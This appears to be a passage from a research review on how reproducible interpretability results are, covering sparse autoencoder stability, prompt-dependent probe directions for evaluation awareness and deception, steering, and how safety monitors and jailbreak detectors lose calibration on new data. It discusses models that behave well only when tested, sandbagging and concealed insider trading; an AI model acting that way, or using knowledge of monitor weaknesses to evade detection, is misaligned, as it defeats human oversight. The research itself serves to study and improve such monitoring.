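Crowding only predicts stability. More data improves stability but takes more computing time, and changing the autoencoder itself can make reconstruction worse. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU, in the last two rows, learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

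| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

The ReLU autoencoders are by far the most stable, but even with 91 active latents they explain less variance than TopK does with 32. This is likely with an L1 penalty, which pulls every entry of z below the value that would give the best reconstruction. Greater stability doesn't always come with less explained variance, though. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

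Gerasimov and colleagues also avoided the trade-off by combining runs. They pooled the latents of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting autoencoder. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and contained more reproducible latents. However, this method requires training several autoencoders to produce one. The brief training made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that directions specific to one run help slightly with reconstruction.

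A penalty on the weights needs only a single run. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that a small L2 penalty raised the share of live latents common to different seeds from under 2% to about 35% in TopK autoencoders on Pythia 70M. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 with 40 active latents per token. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller proportional increase than the increase in their share.

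The researchers suspect that the penalty works mostly by making the dictionary smaller, but they didn't compare it with an ordinary autoencoder of that size. Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries overlap more across training runs supports their suspicion. The regularized autoencoders often had some of the best trade-offs among a set of benchmark scores. One of those scores measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, but an autoencoder can do worse on it and still have a good trade-off because of the other scores. The result therefore doesn't rule out a loss in reconstruction.

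Lim and colleagues studied the same layer of the same model, also with TopK, but got a much higher baseline. In their runs with 64 active latents, 64% of latents had a match above 0.7 in both other seeds. Without the weight penalty, the earlier experiment found such a match for fewer than 10%, even though this figure required only a decoder cosine above 0.7. Lim and colleagues used a dictionary half the size and gave every run its data in the same order. The amount of data could matter even more. Among the latents they could label as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. The percentage of shared latents thus depends at least as much on the training recipe as on the model.

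### Archetypal autoencoders

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to stabilize dictionaries by tying them to the data. In an archetypal autoencoder, every latent is a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to 1. Using all the activations would take too much memory, so in practice the averages run over a smaller set of cluster centers:

D = WC

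Each row of C is a cluster center, and each row of W contains the weights for one latent. A relaxed version adds a small correction of limited length to each latent.

Fel and colleagues studied autoencoders trained on the activations of vision models. For ordinary TopK autoencoders on Meta's DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched latents from different runs was about 0.5. Latents from archetypal autoencoders matched much more closely across runs, and the relaxed version reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

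Brzozowski and Chung attribute the stability to how the dictionaries are initialized. Fel and colleagues' method computes the cluster centers once and starts each latent at one of them, so two runs have identical dictionaries before training begins. The runs differ in their encoder weights and data order, but the stability score compares only the dictionaries.

Brzozowski and Chung repeated the training on Pythia 160M and tracked the average distance (1 minus the cosine) from each latent to its nearest neighbor in the other run. With the shared start, the distance stayed at zero throughout training. With random starts, the distance for the archetypal autoencoder fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for a plain TopK autoencoder, so the archetypal constraint made independent runs converge more slowly.

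They also found that cosine similarity can be misleadingly high, because activations often have a large common average that makes any vectors near it look alike. The mean cosine between different cluster centers was 0.36 in Pythia and 0.30 in DINOv2, and it dropped to almost zero once they subtracted the average. According to their audit, the public code for archetypal autoencoders doesn't subtract the average, although the accompanying paper describes a standardization step that would.

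The test on Pythia covers one model and a fairly short training run. The constraint may have other benefits, such as latents that are easier to relate to real examples. Starting from agreed cluster centers can also be a useful convention, but a latent that recurs because of that convention is no more likely to be one the model uses.

### Removing matched latents

All these scores compare directions. Two latents with similar directions can still be active on different inputs, in which case removing one would not have the same effect as removing the other. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests this on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

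Li trained five ReLU autoencoders for each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each, and matched every one with a latent in each of the other four runs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li separately subtracted the sampled latent's and the matched latent's contributions from the activations, ran the rest of the encoder each time, and recorded the change in its output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes, summed over the test images, is at most a quarter of the squared size of the sampled latent's change. A matched latent whose effect has the same direction but is half as large would just pass.

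| Setting | Latents | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 58% |

Chance can't explain why pairs of latents passed. When Li shuffled which trained latents were paired together, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. No pairs passed either when one latent came from an autoencoder whose directions had stayed random.

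In these three settings, no pair passed unless both its encoder and decoder cosines were above 0.7, but many pairs above 0.7 failed. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 did. The reason becomes clear from the same error measured at the layer where the removal takes place:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activity across all image tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The best ratio is r = cρ, which gives an error of 1 − (cρ)². For the error to be below a quarter, cρ must be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, even if they are active on exactly the same tokens. The usual threshold for a shared latent is therefore too lenient for carrying an edit from one dictionary to another.

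Combining several latents hardly helped. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second autoencoder's latents to imitate the original latent's contribution. Of the 544 to 2,048 pairs per setting with a cosine of 0.7 or less, at most 11 passed this way. So even if two dictionaries cover the same subspace, a researcher may not be able to reproduce the removal of an unmatched latent. Li didn't measure the overlap between subspaces, and language models could give different results.

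The error at the edited layer is also a faster substitute for the full test. It predicted the wrong outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and in DINOv2's layer 6 it took about a hundredth of the extra computing time per pair. But it doesn't reflect differences that arise in later layers. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output, and it still failed the full test on a new set of images.

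## How the choice of prompts changes a direction

Many directions come from a contrast between two framing prompts, such as an instruction to be honest and an instruction to deceive. Researchers have to write these prompts rather than sample them, and most studies use a single pair. The wording of that pair can change the direction far more than the choice of texts does, and repeating the experiment with new texts from the same source won't reveal this effect.

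### Thirty-six pairs of framing prompts

The clearest measurement comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only during tests, so several groups have looked for a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. They compute the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary deployment, and report how well this direction separates new examples. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested how much the result depends on the prompts' wording.

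Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and combined them into 36 pairs. For example, one evaluation framing describes a trial watched by human supervisors, and one deployment framing describes a private chat that nobody records. Noël put every framing around the same task texts, so any difference between the directions had to come from the framings. The experiment covered ten open models from four families, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

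Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the task texts, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs had an average of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Computing the directions from the last token instead of averaging over tokens gave similar figures, 0.98 and 0.35.

Two teams that write their prompts independently should expect a cosine below the measured average of 0.37, because some of the 36 prompt pairs behind that average have a framing in common. According to Noël, a component common to all pairs accounts for 27.3% of the directions' variance, the evaluation framing for 39.9% and the deployment framing for 31.5%. For directions of length one, the expected cosine is the sum of the variance shares of the components that two directions have in common. That is 0.67 for two pairs with the same evaluation framing,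 0.59 for two with the same deployment framing, and 0.27 for two with neither. Of the 630 ways to choose two of the 36 pairs, 450 have no framing in common. The average expected cosine over all 630 is 0.375, which matches the measured value. Two teams with entirely different prompts would get the expected cosine of 0.27, which puts their directions about 74 degrees apart.

Averaging over several framings should increase agreement between teams. If each team uses its own k evaluation framings and k deployment framings, the Spearman–Brown formula, applied to framings instead of texts, gives an expected agreement of 0.27k/(1 + 0.27(k − 1)). This is 0.69 with six framings of each kind, and reaching 0.9 takes about 24 of each. But the common component may include more than the concept, because it also contains anything else that the evaluation framings share and the deployment framings lack, such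 as a more formal tone.

Framing prompts usually change several things at once, which probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) argue that a difference in means is generally a mixture of concepts. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on differences between activations from unsafe and safe replies, and found components related to refusal inside the "unsafe" direction. Removing those components changed the model's behavior in a targeted way. If each pair of framing prompts mixes the intended concept with different unintended ones, each pair will give a different direction. Hiramatsu and colleagues didn't compare framing prompts, so their results make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

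### Why the texts hardly matter here

An agreement of 0.9995 is far above anything in the earlier sections. To see where it comes from, write the activation for text t under framing f as

h(t, f) = μ + a_f + b_t + c_tf

where a_f is the effect of the framing, b_t the effect of the text, and c_tf whatever is specific to the combination. The difference between an evaluation framing e and a deployment framing d is then

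h(t, e) − h(t, d) = a_e − a_d + (c_te − c_td)

The effect of the text cancels completely, so only the last term varies from text to text. The formula for paired texts predicts a gain from pairing, and this is an extreme case of it. In Noël's data, the direction from a single text had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from all the texts, so the noise from one text had only about 1.5% of the squared length of the signal.

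Averaging over tokens reduces the noise further. The framing comes first, and in these models a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so the activations on the framing's tokens are the same whatever text follows. Averaging can't be the main reason for the agreement, though, because the agreement was still 0.98 at the last token.

Other ways of building a contrast are much more sensitive to the choice of texts. Noël repeated the measurement on 204 questions about evaluation that Manek had released. The direction from one question gave a cosine of only 0.138, while directions from halves of the set agreed at 0.931. If the errors of individual questions were independent, 0.138 would imply an agreement of only about 0.6 between halves, so the errors must partly cancel. This is probably because each item contrasts two answer letters to the same question. If A means "evaluation" in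 half of the questions and B does in the other half, the difference from a single question mostly reflects the letters, and the effect of the letters averages out over the set.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same contrast between methods across 36 datasets about the behavior of AI assistants. When opposite instructions created the two conditions, directions from ten pairs of examples usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the direction from 500 pairs. Reaching that similarity took about 150 pairs when the two conditions differed only in the answer at the end.

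A split-half agreement close to 1 can therefore result from how a team built its dataset. Anything peculiar to the framing prompts appears in both halves, so it counts as signal. To find out whether the direction stays similar when the wording changes, a team has to use different framings in the two halves.

### Opposite trends in the same models

Researchers often use a direction to score models and compare them. The usual score for evaluation awareness is the maximum of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers. Noël computed it on 400 standard test items, in which multiple-choice questions about the model's situation count as "testing" and real user requests count as "deployment". The table gives the scores of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 for three of the 36 pairs, all of which use the evaluation framing about the supervised trial. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the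 logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that larger models are more aware of tests if they used only the first pair, but less aware if they used only the last. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones.

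With four models, a range this wide isn't surprising in itself, because every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely if the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to size. However, each pair of prompts gives its own reproducible trend for these four models, so the variation doesn't come from the choice of test items. When Noël fitted each pair's trend separately on two halves of the items, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after the Spearman–Brown correction. The range was also wide in two other families, from −0.62 to almost +1 in six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.84 to almost +1 in four sizes of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2.

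Chaudhary and colleagues reported that evaluation awareness rises with model size, while Manek reported the opposite trend. Noël attributes the disagreement to the prompts, because both correlations fall inside the range from the 36 pairs. This shows that prompts could produce such a disagreement, but almost any correlation would fall inside that range, and the two studies also used different models. Noël could apply only one correction to Chaudhary and colleagues' result, which was to allow for the search over layers, and it reduced their correlation only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56.

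### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with measurements that depend on choices such as which examiner grades a test. It splits the variance of the scores into components, one for each choice and one for each combination of choices. Researchers can use these components to decide which choice to average over to make the measurement more reliable.

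Here the scores depend on the model, the pair of framing prompts and the block of test items. A prompt that raises every model's score equally doesn't affect a comparison between models, so only four components matter:

- σ²_m, the variance between models after averaging over prompts and items
- σ²_mp, the model-by-prompt variance, which is large if different prompts favor different models
- σ²_mi, the same for models and items
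- σ²_res, the remaining variance, specific to one combination of model, prompt and items

With k pairs of prompts and n blocks of items, the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

It is roughly the correlation to expect between two teams' scores if each team measures the same models with its own prompts and items. Researchers conventionally aim for 0.80.

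In the Qwen2.5 models, σ²_m was only 0.8% of the total variance. The coefficients that Noël reports imply that σ²_mp was about 36.5%, σ²_mi about 2.7% and σ²_res about 24%, for an experiment with four blocks of items. Inserting these values gives:

| Design | Calculation | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of prompts, four blocks of items | 0.8 / (0.8 + 36.5 + 2.7/4 + 24/4) | 0.018 |
| One pair of prompts, unlimited items | 0.8 / (0.8 + 36.5) | 0.021 |
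| Unlimited prompts, four blocks of items | 0.8 / (0.8 + 2.7/4) | 0.54 |

Collecting more items raises the coefficient from 0.018 to at most 0.021, because it doesn't reduce the model-by-prompt variance in the denominator. Adding prompts raises the coefficient to 0.541 in Noël's unrounded calculation. Even with unlimited items, a coefficient of 0.80 would require about 180 pairs of prompts.

A low coefficient can also mean that the models differ little. After averaging over all 36 pairs, the four models' scores differed by only 0.023, compared with 0.102 in the published results. Noël estimates that about nine pairs of prompts would be enough for a coefficient of 0.80 if the models really differed as much as the published results suggest. The OLMo 2 models differed more. Differences between models accounted for 13.1% of the variance there, and ten pairs would be enough.

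These numbers are only rough guides to other models, because a variance estimated from four models has three degrees of freedom and the choice of models can change the result completely. For comparisons between families with one pair of prompts, the coefficient rose from 0.00002 to 0.640 when Noël added SmolLM2. Noël rejects the higher figure because all the SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so differences in size could be mistaken for differences between families.

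The prompts also limit the results, because Noël designed them to cover a variety of situations and didn't sample them from the prompts that researchers actually write. A narrower set would have produced a smaller model-by-prompt component. The 36 pairs also contain only six framings of each kind, so treating them as 36 independent draws would overstate the reliability of the full design by more than a factor of two. The finding that the model-by-prompt component was larger than the model component is more secure, because it held in all three families.

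### Line endings, word counts and shuffled labels

Published descriptions also leave technical choices open. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted the same published description. They differed in which layers counted towards the maximum, whether the average included special and blank tokens, whether long prompts were cut off, and which characters marked the end of a line. In one analysis, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point, Windows line endings in a file were enough to reverse the sign of a main result, because they changed how the text split into tokens.

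A classifier that only counted words separated the test set's "testing" and "deployment" items with an AUROC of 0.993. It relied on words such as "choice" for the multiple-choice questions and "write" for the user requests. Text length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. A direction that responds only to the format of a question, and not to evaluation, can therefore score well on these items. The word classifier was trained on the test labels and the probe wasn't, so the comparison doesn't show that counting words works better than the probe.

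Even an arbitrary direction separates such different texts somewhat. Let δ be the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance within a class, in d dimensions. Along a random direction, the squared distance between the means averages |δ|²/d and the variance averages tr(Σ)/d. The d cancels, so the squared separation in units of the standard deviation is about |δ|²/tr(Σ). In the earlier example with 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, this is 16/4,096, which corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.52. For the evaluation items, Noël calculated an AUROC of 0.57 from the activations and measured an average of 0.60. Taking the best of 24 to 36 layers, and counting an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, raises the score further.

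The right comparison for a published score is therefore the score of a direction without the intended meaning, computed in the same way. A label-permuted control provides one by keeping the texts and the procedure but shuffling the labels. For n pairs with activations aᵢ and bᵢ, the shuffled direction is

d(s) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. Repeating this 200 times gives both an average score and its spread.

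Noël applied the control to Manek's scores for the four Qwen2.5 models. The released code contained two ways of formatting the prompts and no record of which one had produced the published scores, so Noël tested each model with both, for a total of eight comparisons. The shuffled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published score. For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 was 2.07 standard deviations above the control with one format and 0.18 with the other. No model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the control with both formats.

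The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. In a wider test that also included directions for refusing harmful requests, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded their control by two standard deviations. Word counts also separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. Models may still be able to recognize tests, but these scores are weak evidence that they can.

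### System prompts for deception probes

The choice of framing prompt also matters most for deception probes. The framing prompt here is a system prompt, a general instruction placed before the conversation. Natarajan and colleagues found that this choice explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC among their 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, and 71.0% when they repeated the analysis on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. On Llama, the layer explained 5.8% and the training dataset 4.5%.

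They then tried to exploit the variation by looking for better prompts. Some of the new prompt pairs varied the wording of the default contrast between honesty and dishonesty. Others each targeted one of 16 types of deception, such as white lies, bluffing or concealment. The table gives the mean AUROC on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies by Gemma 2 9B.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
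| Default prompt pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The researchers used 50 labeled examples from each of three datasets to choose the single best probe, and left those examples out of the evaluation. The probe's gain of 0.032 is therefore a fair estimate of what a team with similar data could expect. For the last row, they ran every targeted probe on each dataset and reported the highest result.

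That last figure is an upper limit, partly because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. One of the datasets has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.70, its measured value on so few replies has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The best of 16 such probes would score about 0.82 on average if their errors were independent. The real bias is smaller because all the probes score the same replies and make many of the same errors.

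A second reason is that a monitor's operators wouldn't know in advance which probe suits the next reply. Natarajan and colleagues argue that operators could reach the ceiling if they knew the type of deception. They generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types, and the matching probe beat the default in 12 cases but was among the top three probes in only 8. The new datasets also came from instructions to deceive in a particular way, which is similar to how the probes were trained.

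A more direct check supports part of their argument. They chose the best probe on one half of each real dataset and tested whether it was also the best on the other half, ten times per dataset. It was in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between prompts aren't just noise. Choosing a probe this way still requires labeled examples of the deception that the monitor will face.

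Different prompts can produce probes that make similar decisions. For six of the deception types, including evasion, exaggeration and white lies, the probes' scores correlated with each other at about 0.85 or more. Scores for a second group of six, including concealment and overt lies, correlated at about 0.53. Some of the 16 prompts are therefore close to interchangeable for detection, though these correlations don't measure how similar the underlying directions are.

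### Whether different directions do the same work

Two directions with a low cosine similarity might still have the same effect when researchers add them to a model's activations. Braun tested this on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat with seven kinds of training prompt, which combined instructions, worked examples and a fixed final answer in different ways. For each of the 36 datasets, Braun computed a difference-in-means direction from each kind of prompt. The cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

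On average, all seven directions pushed the model's answers the intended way, and none was clearly better than the others. Datasets that were easy to steer with one direction were usually easy to steer with the rest. The directions agreed much less on individual questions, and some pairs were negatively correlated, so one tended to work where the other failed. Depending on the kind of prompt, the model's answers moved the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the questions.

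Some of the lowest cosines come from comparing activations before the answer with activations after it, so they reflect token position as well as wording. The choice of method can have just as large an effect. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), sycophancy directions meant for a single layer were nearly perpendicular to those from methods that steer all layers at once.

Braun also found that steering worked better when the differences from individual examples pointed the same way and when the two classes were well separated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that separation predicts steering success across several model families, after controlling for major confounders. A team can therefore use the training activations alone to get some warning that steering may be unreliable.

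There is also a mathematical argument that steering can't identify a unique direction. For small changes, adding v to the activation changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so experiments on outputs can't distinguish them. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) concludes that infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent. Strictly, this requires a v₀ that has no effect on any prompt, and there may be none because J has far more rows than columns. But in practice, directions with a very small effect would be enough.

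Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They compared the difference in means with the direction of greatest variance for five traits in two models. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the steered outputs hardly differed. The outputs could also be similar because neither vector had much effect at the strengths they used. The case with a cosine of −0.54 makes this plausible, because two largely opposed vectors should push the output in opposite directions if their shared axis matters. Adding random perpendicular vectors also changed little, but most random directions have little effect in a space with thousands of dimensions. *SteerCheck* (2026) covers the related question of which controls researchers need before attributing a change in output to the concept a direction is named after.

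Even from the same examples, the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance within a class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ takes full account of which directions are noisy, as a lightly penalized probe would, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

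Detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best with λ at least ten times as large, which brings the direction closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe direction was. These combinations share models and texts, so they are weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would be.

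The size of the loss depends on the concept. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means. Directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for both probing and steering. A team that has validated a probe for detection therefore needs to test its direction separately before steering with it.

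Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted to both models' activations on the same neutral texts. The map from model A's activation space to model B's converts a steering vector from A for use in B. A probe trained on A requires the map from B to A, because B's activations must be converted into A's space before the probe can score them. If M is that map, w is the probe's weight vector and h is an activation from B, the score is w·(Mh) = (Mᵀw)·h, so the probe's weights in model B are Mᵀw.

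The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes, while the transferred differences in means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gap is partly due to the scale, since AUROCs near 1 leave little room for differences to show. On a scale without that ceiling, the probe kept the larger share in 9 of the 12. A direction that detects the same concept in two models may therefore be less effective at changing the second model's behavior.

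## Safety probes and classifiers on new data and new runs

A safety monitor is useful on new data only if it still ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, keeps roughly the false-alarm rate its operators chose, and classifies individual cases correctly. Researchers mostly report AUROC, which measures only the ranking, so a probe's AUROC can stay the same on new data while its false-alarm rate rises several-fold.

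### When a threshold moves to new data

Suppose a probe's scores have a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each class, and harmful texts score 3 points higher on average. The AUROC is 0.983. The team sets the threshold so that 5% of harmless texts exceed it. Then the probe moves to a new source, where a different writing style adds the same vector c to every activation. Every score changes by w·c, so the ranking stays exactly the same, but the threshold is now in the wrong place:

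| Change in all scores | AUROC | False alarms | Harmful texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 5% | 91% |
| +0.5 | 0.983 | 13% | 97% |
| +1 | 0.983 | 26% | 99% |
| −1 | 0.983 | 0.4% | 64% |

If one text in 1,000 is harmful, the original threshold gives about 55 false alarms for each harmful text it catches. After a shift of +1, it gives about 260.

*REDE* (2026) describes the same failure in cancer diagnosis, where scores based on gene activity still ranked tumor samples above healthy ones in new groups of patients, but fixed thresholds no longer separated them. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), researchers fitted a direction and a threshold in each of 20 domains and tested them on the other 19. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. Thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate gave a median rate of 7% in other domains, but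 the rate reached 26–31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found larger errors when they moved from curated prompts to real users' messages. They tested detectors that use a model's internals to recognize jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. They set each detector's threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. A detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. A linear probe on Llama 2 flagged 20%. The small calibration set can't explain these rates, because a threshold set on 200 prompts should miss the 5% target by only about 1.5 percentage points.

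A guardrail can also raise no false alarms after calibration and still raise many on new kinds of data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports on a guardrail that compares texts instead of activations. After calibration, it flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Zero alarms in 192 independent cases would normally put the true false-alarm rate below about 1.6%, but that bound applies only to cases of the same kind.

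The obvious remedy is to reset the threshold on harmless texts from the new source. This requires no attack examples, but it does require enough harmless texts. With 200 texts and a target false positive rate of 1%, only two texts lie above the threshold, and the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

Resetting the threshold restores the original performance if all scores have shifted equally, as in the table, but it can't correct a ranking that has become worse. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on real users' prompts, they controlled false alarms better, but the detectors then missed a large share of the attacks in some families, including some with a high AUROC.

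### High AUROC, low detection

A probe with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at a usable false-alarm rate, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce far too many false alarms. If scores for both classes are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, an AUROC of 0.95 means 75% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate and 50% at 1%. If the harmless scores have twice the standard deviation of the harmful ones, the same AUROC means 16% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

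In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitoring AI agents, the researchers required monitors to detect at least 80% of cases at false-alarm limits of both 5% and 10%. They chose conservative thresholds to allow for sampling error. A monitor that combined activations with observable behavior had an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset, but it detected only 64% of cases at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit.

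On 762 new requests from a second dataset, a monitor based on activations alone had an AUROC of 0.942. At the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected 71% of cases with 1.8% false alarms, so some of the missed cases were due to the threshold being stricter than intended. A threshold meant to give 10% false alarms on this dataset detected 81% of cases but produced 11.4% false alarms. Adding activations to the observable behavior raised detection on the new requests by 8 percentage points at the 5% threshold.

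### Seeds and splits

Changing the data source is a much harder test than retraining on the same source. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 models to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using 817 questions about common misconceptions. They repeated the experiment with three random splits of the questions into training and test sets. The standard deviation of the AUROC was below 0.02 for 10 of the 11 models.

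A standard deviation estimated from three values is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about half to six times the estimate. But the standard deviations are low for ten models, so we can be fairly confident that AUROC varies little within this dataset.

When the researchers tested probes on other datasets, the standard deviation rose to about 0.20 for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Two runs would then differ by about 0.23 on average, enough for a probe to look useful in one run and useless in the other. Gemma isn't among the eight models in the paper's main transfer results, so it is unclear which transfers its figure covers.

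Cho and colleagues suggest that these models and datasets may be a poor match. Another possible reason is that the training data barely constrain many of the probe's weights, which matters more on a dataset where the activations vary in other directions.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found a large spread even without changing the data. Their probes read from the activations who is supposed to leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". They tested each probe on 48 sentences, leaving out one at a time and training on the other 47. These are accuracies, so chance is 0.5:

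| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3 0.6B Instruct | 0.833 | 0.812 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Gemma 4 E4B Base | 0.604 | 0.479 | 0.625 |

The gap between 0.479 and 0.625 is only seven sentences, but all three seeds used the same sentences, so the difference must come from the training procedure. Lu and colleagues trained each probe for a fixed 100 epochs with no penalty on the weights, so the random starting weights could still influence the result. Adding an L2 penalty and training until the weights stop changing should remove nearly all of this variation.

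The Gemma probe may also have detected no real signal to reproduce. The table shows each model's best combination of layer and token positions. If 20 independent probes guessed at random on 48 sentences, the best one would average about 63% accuracy. For Qwen3 14B, where the signal is strong, changing the seed changed the result for only one sentence.

In the code for the detector MTK, one random seed determines the reference prompts, the sample of attacks and the random parts of the classifier, so rerunning with new seeds can't show which of these matters. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore also changed the reference prompts alone. This substantially changed how many attacks of some kinds the detector caught, and a set of prompts that improved detection of one kind could worsen detection of others.

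### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

Besides sandbagging, Yoo and Skapars tested their role-play probe on two datasets in which the model plays a stock trader who conceals insider trading, either in a report to a manager or when the manager asks about it directly. As before, the comparison is with new probes trained on the target, within the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most:

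| Target dataset | AUROC of role-play probe | AUROC of probe trained on target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, direct question | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The role-play probe misses much of the information in the activations on the insider trading reports, as it does on sandbagging. But its presence there doesn't show that the model represents all these kinds of deception in the same way, because a probe trained on sandbagging replies could rely on something peculiar to that dataset.

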